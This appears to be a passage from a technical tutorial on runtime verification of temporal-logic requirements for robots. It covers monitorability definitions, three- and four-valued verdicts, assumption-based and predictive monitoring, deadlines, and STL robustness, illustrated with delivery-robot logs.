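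Suppose a robot must either be in diagnostic mode at state 1 or return to its dock again and again, written "X diagnostic or G F dock". Before the run, a verdict is still possible, because diagnostic mode at state 1 would make the formula true. If the robot isn't in diagnostic mode at state 1, only G F dock is left, and no further log can decide that, so the monitor may as well stop. Bauer and colleagues call such a trace an ugly prefix, meaning that no finite extension of it is a good or bad prefix.

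Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable only if it has no ugly prefixes. "X diagnostic or G F dock" is therefore not monitorable, and Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), classify a formula of the same form as non-monitorable. But "X diagnostic or G F dock" is weakly monitorable in the terminology of Amjad and colleagues, which requires only one conclusive finite trace. They note that researchers often attribute this weaker definition to Pnueli and Zaks. It applies the Pnueli–Zaks condition once, before the run starts.

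Amjad and colleagues (2026) arrange these definitions in a hierarchy. Each condition in the table is stricter than the one above it, and each example except the last fails the condition in the row below.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly monitorable | At least one finite trace is conclusive. | X diagnostic or G F dock |
| Monitorable (Bauer and colleagues) | Every finite trace has a conclusive extension. | F stop or G F dock |
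| Obligation | "And", "or" and "not" can build the property from safety and guarantee properties. | G safe and F goal |
| Safety or guarantee | Every violation has a bad prefix, or every satisfaction has a good prefix. | G safe |
| Strongly monitorable | Every infinite trace has a conclusive prefix. | X safe |

Under the definition by Bauer and colleagues, a property is monitorable if a verdict remains possible after any finite trace, even if a particular run never produces one. For example, the formula "F stop or G F dock", where "stop" means that someone presses the emergency stop, is monitorable because pressing it after any finite trace makes the formula true. If nobody presses it, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

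Monitorability also doesn't determine which verdict is possible. F goal is monitorable, but an alarm for its violation can never go off. A more useful condition for alarms is what Amjad and colleagues call bad monitorability, which requires at least one bad prefix (or a property that nothing can violate). "G safe and F goal" meets this condition. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter notion, partial monitorability, which requires a monitor to catch either all violations or all satisfactions. "G safe and F goal" fails this because the monitor misses the violation whenever a robot stays safe but never reaches the goal. The paper describes a general trade-off between what people expect of monitors and how many specifications can be monitored.

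Even so, the definition by Bauer and colleagues has a practical advantage. If two formulas are monitorable in their sense, so are their conjunction, their disjunction and their negations. For the conjunction, any finite trace can be extended until the first formula has a verdict. If it is false, the conjunction is false. If it is true, the trace can be extended further until the second formula has a verdict, which decides the conjunction. Conjunction does not always preserve weak monitorability. "G F dock or X diagnostic" and "G F dock or X not diagnostic" are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to G F dock, which no finite trace can decide.

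The result covers only finite lists of requirements. "At least one visit to the dock", "at least two visits" and so on are each monitorable, but requiring all of them, without end, is equivalent to G F dock, which is not monitorable.

#### A property that is neither safety nor guarantee

Bauer and colleagues wanted to correct the popular belief that monitoring is suitable only for safety properties. Their counterexample has the form ((p or q) U r) or G p. For a robot, it could be:

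`((dock or lane) U delivery) or G dock`

The formula requires the robot to stay at its dock or in its marked lane until it makes a delivery, or else to remain at the dock forever. A delivery makes the formula true if the robot has stayed in those places until then. The formula becomes false if the robot reaches a state outside both places without having made a delivery in that state or earlier. Any undecided trace can therefore still lead to a verdict.

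The formula isn't a guarantee property, because a robot that stays docked forever satisfies it without ever producing a good prefix. It isn't a safety property either, because a robot that drives up and down its lane forever violates it without ever producing a bad prefix. The monitor reports "inconclusive" forever for both robots, so even someone who could foresee those verdicts couldn't tell whether a run satisfies the formula. With a safety property, they could conclude that it does.

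#### Testing a formula before deployment

The three-valued monitor built in advance from the formula is a finite graph, so an ordinary graph search can also show whether the formula is monitorable. If neither "true" nor "false" is reachable from the starting state, the monitor is useless. If some inconclusive state has no path to either verdict, the formula has ugly prefixes, and the monitor can stop when it enters that state.

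The size of the graph makes this check difficult. Bollig reports that deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known upper bound on the memory needed is exponential.

The choice between the two main definitions may not matter for typical formulas. In the software specifications that Bauer and colleagues tested, every formula that some finite trace can decide had no ugly prefixes, so the weak definition and their own definition classify every formula in the collection the same way.

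### Verdicts that depend on an assumption

An assumption about the robot removes some of the continuations that LTL3 has to consider, and the ones that remain may all agree.

Suppose a robot docks and powers off at state 12, having never entered the isolation ward or reached its delivery point. The engineer assumes that a docked, powered-off robot stays that way, and that the dock is neither in the ward nor at the delivery point. The robot is then at its dock in every later state of every continuation these assumptions allow.

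| Formula | LTL3 verdict | Verdict under the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| G not ward | inconclusive | true |
| F goal | inconclusive | false |
| G (low battery implies F dock) | inconclusive | true |
| G F dock | inconclusive | true |
| F G dock | inconclusive | true |
| G safe | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Without the assumption, three of these formulas cannot be decided on any finite trace. Even with it, G safe remains undecided, because clearance also depends on what moves near the parked robot. To confirm G safe, the engineer would need a further assumption, for example that the dock is behind a locked door.

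But a caretaker might switch the robot back on at state 40. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for logs that contradict the assumption. Without it, such a log would be both "true" and "false", because if no continuation satisfies the assumption, then trivially all continuations that do so satisfy the formula and all of them violate it. A "true" verdict under an assumption can therefore still change to "out-of-model", but never to "false".

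For an assumption A written in LTL, two ordinary LTL3 monitors are enough to compute all four verdicts. One checks "A implies φ" and the other checks "A implies not φ":

| "A implies φ" | "A implies not φ" | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | not true | true |
| not true | true | false |
| true | true | out-of-model |
| not true | not true | inconclusive |

Assumptions can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier or make up for missing data. An example by Cimatti and colleagues can be applied to a robot that tests its own brakes. The requirement is that a test succeeds within the first ten seconds and that no brake fault occurs in the first twenty. Without an assumption, the monitor can't confirm this until the twenty seconds are over. The added assumption is that no fault ever occurs within ten seconds of a successful test. If tests succeed at second 0, once between seconds 6 and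 7, and once between seconds 15 and 16, this assumption rules out a fault for the full twenty seconds. The monitor can then confirm the requirement at second 16, even if it has no sensor for brake faults and doesn't know the exact times of the later tests.

Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, likewise use declared assumptions to get more precise verdicts when inputs are imprecise or missing. They tried their method on car emissions tests and heart-rate monitoring.

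An assumption can be wrong, however, without the log ever showing it. The monitor reports "out-of-model" exactly when the log is a bad prefix of the assumption. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so if the assumption is one, the monitor can never report that it has failed. In the extreme case, an engineer who assumes F goal gets "true" for F goal before the robot moves, and no later log can show that the assumption was wrong. Safety properties are preferable as assumptions because the log eventually shows any failure if recording continues. The assumption about the powered-off robot is a safety property.

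*Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) notes that knowledge of the system can change whether a property is monitorable. This knowledge can make an unmonitorable property monitorable, or the reverse. For example, "F stop or G F dock" is monitorable in general, but if the robot has no emergency stop button, "F stop" can never become true. That leaves only "G F dock", which no finite trajectory can decide.

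### Why a repeated state does not prove a loop

A robot that has passed the same four points repeatedly may still dock later. Concluding that it never will assumes that the logged state determines what happens next. A log that omits part of the physical state doesn't support that assumption, as the delivery robot's two identical-looking states showed. With a recurrent policy, the assumption can fail even if the log contains the complete physical state.

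A recurrent policy carries a memory h from one step to the next. Its action depends on the memory as well as on the current state, and each step updates the memory:

`u_t = π(x_t, h_t)        h_(t+1) = g(x_t, h_t)`

Suppose a robot patrols a corridor through points A, B, C and D, and its memory counts the laps. After three laps it turns off at A and goes to its dock. Another robot has no memory and circles forever. Their logs are identical up to state 12:

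| States | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that counts laps | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D | A | dock |
| Robot without memory | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D | A | B |

F dock is true of one run and false of the other. At state 12, no method that uses only the log can distinguish them, so "inconclusive" is the only correct verdict. Observing more laps wouldn't help, because for any number of laps there is a policy that counts one more. If the monitor assumed the repetition would continue, it would report F dock as false at state 12 and "out-of-model" one second later.

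Logging the memory h as well would make the inference valid if the policy and its surroundings were both deterministic, because once the physical state and the memory recur together, everything after them must recur too. If either involves chance, the recurrence shows only that the loop can repeat. An exact recurrence may also take far too long to be useful. A memory of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^2048 possible values, so the finite number of states puts no practical limit on how long the robot can go without repeating itself.

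A policy can have hidden memory even without a recurrent network. If it returns several actions at a time, the pending actions affect what the robot does next, but a log of physical states doesn't include them.

Statistical methods need a similar assumption. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system is an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The monitor uses the observed run to build a chain on which the formula has probability 0 or 1, then reports "false" or "true" with a level of confidence. This always gives a verdict, even for formulas that LTL3 can never decide. But the positions of the robot that counts laps don't form a Markov chain, because what follows A depends on the hidden count. A chain built from its first twelve positions would contain only the loop,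 so F dock would have probability 0 just before the robot docked.

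## What to report while the verdict is still open

An LTL3 monitor for G safe reports only "inconclusive" throughout a safe episode, and one for G (low battery implies F dock) never reports anything else. An operator would still want to know whether the robot has had no low-battery warning all day or has been driving on a low battery for ten minutes. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* describes this problem and proposes a more detailed verdict for traces that leave a formula undecided.

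### Four verdicts instead of three

Their longer report, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), calls the resulting logic RV-LTL, for Runtime Verification LTL. RV-LTL keeps the conclusive verdicts of LTL3. If LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL uses the neutral view, which judges the trace as if it ended now:

| LTL3 | Neutral view | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| true | not needed | true |
| false | not needed | false |
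| inconclusive | true | presumably true |
| inconclusive | false | presumably false |

The next table applies this to the delivery robot. The last column assumes that the run continued and the robot reached its dock safely at state 8.

| Formula | States 0–4 | States 5–7 | State 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |
| F goal | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false |
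| G (low battery implies F dock) | presumably true | **presumably false** | presumably true |

No warning occurs up to state 4, so a run that ended there would satisfy the battery requirement. At state 5 the battery is low and the robot isn't at its dock. A run that ended there would leave the warning unanswered, so the verdict changes to "presumably false". It changes back when the robot docks.

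The word "presumably" is misleading, because the definition is not based on likelihood. F goal is "presumably false" one second after the robot sets off, although nothing has gone wrong. G F dock is "presumably true" exactly when the robot is at its dock, so a robot that returns every hour gets "presumably false" most of the time. An operator should read "presumably true" as "nothing outstanding" and "presumably false" as "something outstanding". Displaying how long an obligation has been open also helps, since the verdict is the same after one second and after ten minutes.

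To compute RV-LTL, Bauer and colleagues run an LTL3 monitor alongside a monitor for the neutral view. For the battery requirement, the LTL3 monitor has a single inconclusive state, so the verdict depends only on the other monitor, which needs just two states, "no warning open" and "warning open". In the worst case, the combined monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as for LTL3.

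### Monitors for runs that will end

RV-LTL assumes that the run continues forever. For a robot that will switch itself off after one delivery, the possible continuations are finite. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define four verdicts for this case:

- **Permanently true:** the trace satisfies the formula under LTLf, and so does every finite extension.
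- **Temporarily true:** the trace satisfies the formula, but some finite extension violates it.
- **Temporarily false:** the trace violates the formula, but some finite extension satisfies it.
- **Permanently false:** the trace violates the formula, and so does every finite extension.

On many formulas the two schemes differ only in their wording. On others they disagree about whether the verdict is final, as these verdicts after state 7 of the delivery robot's log show:

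| Formula | RV-LTL | Four-state LTLf monitor |
|---|---|---|
| G (low battery implies F dock) | presumably false | temporarily false |
| G F dock and G F not dock | presumably false | permanently false |
| G (safe implies X safe) | presumably false | permanently false |
| G X true | true | permanently false |

An infinite run can satisfy "G F dock and G F not dock", which has the form of Bauer and Haslum's example, but a finite run cannot. G (safe implies X safe) fails on every finite trace that starts in a safe state, because its "next" operator is strong. G X true, which means "there is always a next state", is true of every infinite run and false of every finite run with at least one state, so the schemes give opposite final verdicts on this formula.

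Before choosing between them, an engineer therefore has to know whether the run will end. A "permanently false" verdict at the start of a job may mean only that someone wrote the requirement for a robot in continuous service.

The LTLf monitor is simpler to build because it needs no Büchi automata. The engineer translates the formula into a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy it. An accepting state gets the verdict "temporarily true" if a path leads from it to a non-accepting state, and "permanently true" otherwise. Likewise, a non-accepting state gets "temporarily false" if a path leads from it to an accepting state, and "permanently false" otherwise. When the robot switches itself off, the trace can no longer be extended, so the current verdict becomes permanent.

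De Giacomo and colleagues also let an engineer write metaconstraints, which are requirements about the verdicts of other requirements. A compensation constraint, for example, takes effect when another constraint becomes permanently false. If a hospital robot violates "never enter the isolation ward", a compensation constraint could require it to go to the cleaning station eventually. The richer logic LDLf can express "this formula is now permanently false" as a formula, so the same construction produces monitors for metaconstraints. They implemented the method as a plug-in for ProM, a program for analysing business processes.

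### Four requirements for a monitoring logic

Bauer and colleagues compare finite-trace versions of LTL by four requirements, which they call maxims:

- **Existential next:** X φ is true only if a next state exists and satisfies φ. The one exception is a φ that every infinite trace satisfies.
- **Complementation by negation:** a formula and its negation have opposite verdicts, and the two verdicts differ.
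- **Impartiality:** a verdict of true or false is allowed only if all infinite continuations agree on it.
- **Anticipation:** once all infinite continuations agree, the verdict must be true or false accordingly.

| Requirement | Weak | Neutral | Strong | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential next | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Complementation by negation | no | yes | no | no | yes |
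| Impartiality | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anticipation | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A logic with only two verdicts cannot be impartial, because it must assign true or false to every undecided formula. The neutral view also fails anticipation, because it evaluates the formula `X true` as false at the last recorded state, although every continuation satisfies it.

LTL3 fails only the complementation requirement, because it gives an undecided formula and its negation the same verdict, "inconclusive". This verdict lacks detail but is correct, since neither formula has been settled. LTL3 already meets impartiality and anticipation, the two requirements that protect an operator from a wrong final verdict.

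RV-LTL meets all four, but unlike LTL3, it can give different verdicts to formulas that are equivalent in LTL. After the delivery robot's state 0, for example, "not X safe" is presumably true and "X not safe" is presumably false. Rewriting a requirement as an equivalent formula can therefore change the presumptive verdict the operator sees, but not a conclusive verdict, because those come from LTL3.

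The four-state LTLf monitor violates impartiality as defined here over infinite continuations, for example in its verdict on G X true. It satisfies both impartiality and anticipation if the definitions use finite continuations instead.

### Using the robot's own history

RV-LTL considers only what is outstanding at the end of the trace. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, show with an example of requests and grants why this can be unsatisfactory. In terms of batteries and docks, their two traces are:

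| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | low battery | – | dock | low battery | – | – | – |
| Robot B | low battery | – | dock | low battery | – | dock | low battery |

In both logs, the robot has not docked since its last warning, so RV-LTL reports "presumably false" for both. But robot B docked two states after each earlier warning, and its log ends less than two states after the last one. Robot A has already gone at least two states without docking since its last warning.

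The counting semantics gives a formula two numbers at each state. The first is the smallest number of further states after which a trace could show that the formula is satisfied, and the second is the same for a violation. The symbol ∞ means that only an infinite run could show it, and "–" means that it is impossible. For "low battery implies F dock", the pairs at the states with a warning are:

| State | 0 | 3 | 6 |
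|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | (2, –) | (4, ∞) | no warning |
| Robot B | (2, –) | (2, –) | (1, ∞) |

Robot A's second warning came at state 3, and the earliest state at which it could still dock is state 7. That wait of four states would exceed its longest completed wait, which was two, so the verdict for state 3 is "presumably false". Robot B could still dock one state after its last warning, which is within its longest earlier wait, so the verdict for state 6 is "presumably true". "Always" takes the worst verdict over all states, so the verdict for the whole requirement is "presumably false" for robot A and "presumably true" for robot B.

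This rule has some awkward consequences. A state without a warning counts as satisfied after zero steps. If a robot's first warning comes after a stretch of such states, the longest earlier wait is zero and the verdict is immediately "presumably false". This happens to the delivery robot at state 5. Conversely, a single ten-minute wait makes the verdict "presumably true" for every later wait of up to ten minutes. The rule compares the robot with its own past behaviour, which may have been poor throughout.

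Bartocci and colleagues tested the counting semantics on ten hand-made pairs of formulas and traces, not on a running system. It gave a presumptive verdict on all ten pairs, whereas LTL3 was inconclusive on all of them. They report as a weakness that the counting semantics can give equivalent formulas different verdicts. On a trace where g was true in every second state, the verdict was "presumably false" for G (F r or F g) but "presumably true" for (G F r) or (G F g).

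The method also gives up anticipation for speed. It evaluates a formula in polynomial time but does not detect formulas that are always true or always false. For example, it cannot establish before the first state that "p or not p" must hold. Bartocci and colleagues suggest drawing the earlier waits from a database of traces. That would help a robot whose own log contains no answered warnings.

### Grading the violation

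For G safe, LTL3 gives the same "false" to a robot that was unsafe for one second and to one that was never safe at all. Robust LTL (rLTL) distinguishes degrees of violation. It evaluates "always p" as four separate claims, from strongest to weakest:

1. p holds at every state (G p).
2. p holds at every state from some point on (F G p).
3. p holds again and again, without end (G F p).
4. p holds at least once (F p).

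On an infinite run, each claim gets a 1 or a 0. Since each claim implies the next, only five results are possible: 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001 and 0000. Mascle, Neider and colleagues apply the three-valued reading to each claim separately in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, and write "?" when the finite trace doesn't decide a claim.

Take the variant of the delivery robot's log in which the clearance at state 4 is 0.2 metres:

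| After state | G safe | F G safe | G F safe | F safe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ? | ? | ? | ? | ???? |
| 0 to 3 | ? | ? | ? | 1 | ???1 |
| 4 to 7 | 0 | ? | ? | 1 | 0??1 |

In an example from Mascle and colleagues, a drone must fly stably throughout its mission but takes off in bad weather. The output goes from ???? to 0??? during the shaky take-off, then to 0??1 when the drone is stable. Once the output for G safe reaches 0??1, it can't change again, because no finite trace decides the middle two claims. A robot that is unsafe for one second in an hour therefore gets the same output as one that is safe for only one second.

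The grading is more useful when a requirement depends on an assumption, such as "if the corridor is always clear, the robot is always safe". In ordinary LTL, if the corridor is blocked for one second, this requirement is permanently satisfied, whatever the robot does. For the full value 1111, robust LTL also requires that if the corridor is clear from some point on, the robot is safe from some point on. A brief blockage therefore excuses only temporary unsafe behavior.

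Mascle and colleagues tested robust LTL monitors on the 97 software specifications that Bauer and colleagues had used to test LTL3 monitors. All 97 were monitorable under robust LTL, including the 43 that no finite trace can decide under LTL3. For 76 formulas (78.4%), the robust monitor had more distinct outputs than the LTL3 monitor. On the 54 formulas monitorable under both logics, robust monitors were about 1.5 times as large as LTL3 monitors on average and took around 2.6 seconds to build, compared with 0.1 seconds for LTL3. No robust monitor had more than eight states.

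The figure of 97 out of 97 uses a weak definition of monitorability. A formula counts as monitorable if, after any finite trace, some extension decides at least one of the four claims. G (low battery implies F dock) qualifies because a single state without a warning decides the weakest claim. On the delivery robot's episode, the output is ???1 from state 0 onwards and doesn't change when the battery runs low at state 5. RV-LTL is the more informative of the two for an unanswered warning.

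### Predicting the rest of the run

None of these verdicts estimates how the run will continue. Assumptions about the system can rule out some continuations. In *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, Leucker takes these assumptions from a model that includes every possible behaviour of the program. Few learned controllers come with such a model, so other work trains a predictor on recorded runs and measures how wrong its predictions tend to be.

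Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use formulas with deadlines, which a trace of known length always decides. Each trajectory has a margin, a signed number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula. Suppose the delivery robot must keep a clearance of at least 0.3 metres from state 0 to state 20. The margin is the lowest clearance minus 0.3 metres. To give a verdict at state 7 that is correct with 90% probability, the method proceeds as follows:

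1. Train a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, to continue a trajectory from its first eight states.
2. Take complete runs that the training didn't use, say 19 of them. Give the predictor only states 0 to 7 of each, and subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. A large positive difference means that the predictor was too optimistic.
3. Sort the 19 differences and multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18. The 18th smallest difference is the correction C.
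4. In the new run, subtract C from the predicted margin. If the result is positive, report that the robot will satisfy the requirement.

The robot's lowest clearance so far was 0.4 metres, at state 4. If the predictor outputs nothing lower, the predicted margin is 0.1 metres. A correction of 0.06 metres leaves 0.04 metres, so the monitor gives a favourable verdict, but it can't do so with a correction of 0.15 metres, which is larger than the margin.

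Step 3 is called conformal prediction. It works because the new run comes from the same source as the 19 calibration runs, so its difference is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is at least 18 in 20. This holds however poor the predictor is, though a poor predictor produces a large correction and few favourable verdicts. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration runs and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99, because with fewer the required place in the ranking doesn't exist and the correction is infinite.

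The 90% is an average over all runs and all sets of calibration data, which Lindemann and colleagues call marginal coverage. It isn't the probability that this robot, in its current situation, will stay safe. Suppose the monitor gives a favourable verdict in half of all runs. Up to 10% of all runs may violate the requirement despite such a verdict, so as many as one in five favourable verdicts may be wrong.

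The guarantee also applies only to a verdict at one chosen state. If the monitor repeats the procedure every second, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in the episode can exceed 10%. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results at a 10% error level for calibration at a random time and for calibration over the whole episode.

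Lindemann and colleagues call the procedure above the direct method. Their indirect method instead calculates a region likely to contain each future state, then finds the worst margin that these regions allow. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe versions of both in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. The direct method is statistically tight, and the indirect method can show which part of the formula is at risk. In both, the predictor forecasts states rather than verdicts, so it doesn't need retraining for a new requirement.

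Lindemann and colleagues tested their methods in numerical experiments with an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. They illustrate the benefit of predicting during a run with a simpler system that must stay within a given range from time 150 to time 250. Before the start, the best available estimate is a 0.5 probability that it will. At time 100, predictions based on the run so far allow a more confident answer.

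### When the controller or its surroundings change

The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from a different source than the calibration runs. The engineer may have calibrated in a simulator or retrained the policy since calibrating, or the hospital may have moved beds into the corridor. The monitor still attaches "90%" to its verdicts in these cases, because the calculation doesn't check whether the calibration errors still apply.

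Zhao and colleagues assume a known limit ε on how far the distribution of deployed runs can be from the calibration distribution, and they enlarge the correction to cover the worst case within that limit. One distance they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any single event. If ε is 0.05 under this distance, an ordinary 90% guarantee falls to 85% at worst. To restore 90%, the engineer can calibrate for 95%, which requires at least 19 calibration runs and usually a larger correction. If ε is 0.1 or more, no finite correction can guarantee 90% in general.

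Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know ε exactly in advance, and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. They tested their method in a drone swarm simulator, and their example of a changed distribution is a swarm in which one drone deliberately ignores the control strategy. If an engineer sets ε too low for such a drone, the guarantee doesn't hold.

Another approach gives more weight to the calibration runs that resemble deployment. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more or less likely each trajectory is in deployment than in training and weights the calibration accordingly. The method learns formulas from data rather than monitoring them, but the same difference between calibration and deployment affects monitoring. It also refines the model with a small set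 of trajectories from deployment, which an engineer doesn't have before the first real runs.

Weights cannot make up for situations that never occur in the calibration data. Zhao and colleagues' distance similarly requires that every kind of run possible in deployment was also possible in calibration. If the real corridor has a door that opens outwards and the simulated one does not, neither method covers a collision with that door.

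As a partial check, the engineer can compare each completed run's actual margin with the one the monitor predicted. If the difference exceeds the correction in far more than one run in ten, the calibration data no longer fit the robot, and further verdicts require new data.

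## Giving always and eventually a deadline

An unbounded G or F can stay undecided forever, because a state not yet in the log may still change the verdict. A deadline limits which states count. "Safe for the first seven seconds" and "at the goal within five seconds" each depend only on a fixed stretch of the run, so their verdicts are final once the log covers it.

### Bounded operators and the horizon

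For a log with one state per second and whole numbers a ≤ b, the bounded operators are:

- F[a,b] φ holds at i if φ holds at some position from i + a to i + b.
- G[a,b] φ holds at i if φ holds at every position from i + a to i + b.

The window moves with i, so in G[0,7] (low battery implies F[0,4] dock), the four seconds start at each low-battery warning, not at the start of the episode.

The horizon h of a formula is the number of further states after which the formula is certain to be decided. It follows from the way the formula is built:

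`h(p) = 0`

`h(not φ) = h(φ)`

`h(φ or ψ) = the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ)`

`h(G[a,b] φ) = h(F[a,b] φ) = b + h(φ)`

For example, F[0,2] G[0,3] safe has a horizon of 2 + 3 = 5. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a Python library for monitoring, calls this number the temporal depth. Its rules add one for each "next". For "until", they add the upper bound of the time interval, as for F, to the larger horizon of its two parts.

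The truth value of φ at position i depends only on the labels from i to i + h(φ). A proposition depends only on the label at i. Formulas built with "not" and "or" depend on no positions beyond those their parts depend on. G[a,b] φ and F[a,b] φ depend on the value of φ at positions up to i + b, and each of those values depends on labels at most h(φ) positions later, so the last label that can matter is at i + b + h(φ). Once a log contains state h(φ), φ has the same truth value at position 0 in every continuation, so the verdict is conclusive. The weak, neutral and strong views also give the same verdict, because they differ only in how they treat states past the end of the log.

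G[0,7] safe has a horizon of 7, and all eight states in the delivery robot's log are safe, so the formula is true. F[0,5] goal has a horizon of 5, and the robot isn't at its goal in states 0 to 5, so this formula is false. Both verdicts are final, even though a time limit cut the run off at state 7.

The horizon is only an upper limit, because it is computed from the formula alone. G[0,7] (low battery implies F[0,4] dock) has a horizon of 7 + 4 = 11, since a warning at state 7 would give the robot until state 11 to dock. But in this episode's log, the only warning through state 7 came at state 5, so the robot has until state 9, and states 10 and 11 cannot affect the verdict. If the robot docks at state 8, the formula becomes true there. If it has not docked by state 9, the formula becomes false there.

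### Choosing the deadline

A deadline makes "eventually" stricter and "always" more lenient, so a verdict on the bounded formula carries over to the unbounded one in only one direction:

| Verdict on the bounded formula | Consequence for the unbounded formula |
|---|---|
| F[0,5] goal is true | F goal is true |
| F[0,5] goal is false | F goal may still come true |
| G[0,7] safe is true | G safe may still fail |
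| G[0,7] safe is false | G safe is false |

A robot that misses its five-second deadline may be two metres from the delivery point and about to arrive, or it may have driven off in the wrong direction. The verdict is the same in both cases, so a report should also give the arrival time, if there is one.

The deadline should come from whatever makes lateness harmful. Suppose a low-battery warning leaves enough charge for ten minutes of driving, and the longest route to the dock takes six. A deadline above ten minutes would pass robots that had already stopped in a corridor, and one below six would fail robots that drove straight to the dock. Any deadline in between is defensible, but the engineer should choose it before looking at the logs, because someone who chooses it afterwards can turn almost any late arrival into a pass.

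The outer "always" can stay unbounded, as in G (low battery implies F[0,4] dock), which makes the formula a safety property. A missed deadline refutes it, as happens at state 9 in the example, but no log can confirm it. This form suits an alarm on a robot in continuous service. Adding an outer bound lets a monitor return "true", but the formula then doesn't cover warnings after the bound. With G[0,7], a failure to dock after a warning at state 8 would not violate the formula.

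Recordings have to be longer than the outer bound. To check every warning in the first hour against a ten-minute deadline, the log must cover seventy minutes, because the deadline for a warning at the end of the hour falls ten minutes later.

Deadlines also let G F express "again and again" on a finite trace. Without them, G F dock requires only that the robot be at its dock in the last state of a completed trace. G[0,3600] F[0,600] dock requires that, from every second in the first hour, the robot be at its dock within the next ten minutes. Its horizon is 4,200 seconds, and on a log of that length the last state has no special role.

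### Measuring the margin

Labels don't show how close the robot came to an obstacle. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, replaces them with numerical conditions such as "clearance ≥ 0.3" and puts time bounds on the temporal operators. The upper bound can be infinite, so STL also includes the unbounded G and F.

Besides a truth value, an STL formula has a robustness, written ρ. This is the margin that Lindemann and colleagues predict, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a numerical condition, ρ is the distance from the threshold, with a minus sign if the condition fails:

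`ρ(clearance ≥ 0.3) at i = clearance at i - 0.3`

`ρ(not φ) = -ρ(φ)`

`ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)`

`ρ(φ or ψ) = the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)`

`ρ(G[a,b] φ) at i = the smallest ρ(φ) from i + a to i + b`

`ρ(F[a,b] φ) at i = the largest ρ(φ) from i + a to i + b`

To compute robustness, G takes the minimum over its states instead of joining them with "and", and F takes the maximum instead of joining them with "or". The robot's lowest clearance was 0.4 metres, at state 4, so G[0,7] safe has a robustness of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 metres. For F[0,5] goal, suppose "goal" means within 0.5 metres of the delivery point and the robot's closest approach in the first five seconds was 2 metres. The robustness is then 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 metres.

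Authors disagree about how to treat a robustness of exactly zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, count it as satisfied, although their basic conditions have the form f(x) > 0, which is false when f(x) is zero. Negating a formula flips the sign of its robustness, so if zero counts as satisfied, a formula with zero robustness and its negation both pass. A monitor can avoid this problem by using the labels whenever the robustness is zero.

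Robustness also limits the effect of measurement errors. If no margin in the calculation changes by more than e, neither does the minimum or maximum of those margins, and the same holds at every level of the formula. Errors below 0.1 metres in the clearance readings therefore can't change the verdict on G[0,7] safe, but an error of 0.15 metres at state 4 could.

The number depends only on the worst moment, or on the best one for "eventually". A robot that spends one second at 0.4 metres gets the same 0.1 as a robot that spends the whole episode there.

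Robustness is harder to interpret when a formula mixes quantities. Suppose "low battery" means a charge below 20% and "dock" means being within 0.5 metres of the dock. The charge is 19%, and the robot gets no closer than 30 metres before the deadline. "Low battery implies F[0,4] dock" means "not low battery, or F[0,4] dock", so its robustness is the larger of −1 (percentage point) and −29.5 (metres), which is −1. This looks like a narrow miss, but only because a charge one point higher would have removed the requirement to dock.

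Yamaguchi and colleagues address this with a variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. In one of their examples, a request must receive a grant within five time units, and both signals count as "on" at 3 or above. One violating run has an ordinary robustness of −1, because the request exceeded its threshold by 1. With the request held fixed, the score is −2, because the grant fell short of its threshold by 2. In another run, where no request occurs, the ordinary robustness is +1, but the variant gives +∞, which shows that the run did not test the system's response. For the robot, holding the battery level fixed gives −29.5.

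### Robustness before the run is over

At state 4 of the episode, an online monitor has received five clearances, and the rest of the run may go well or badly. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this situation with an interval from the smallest to the largest robustness that any continuation could produce.

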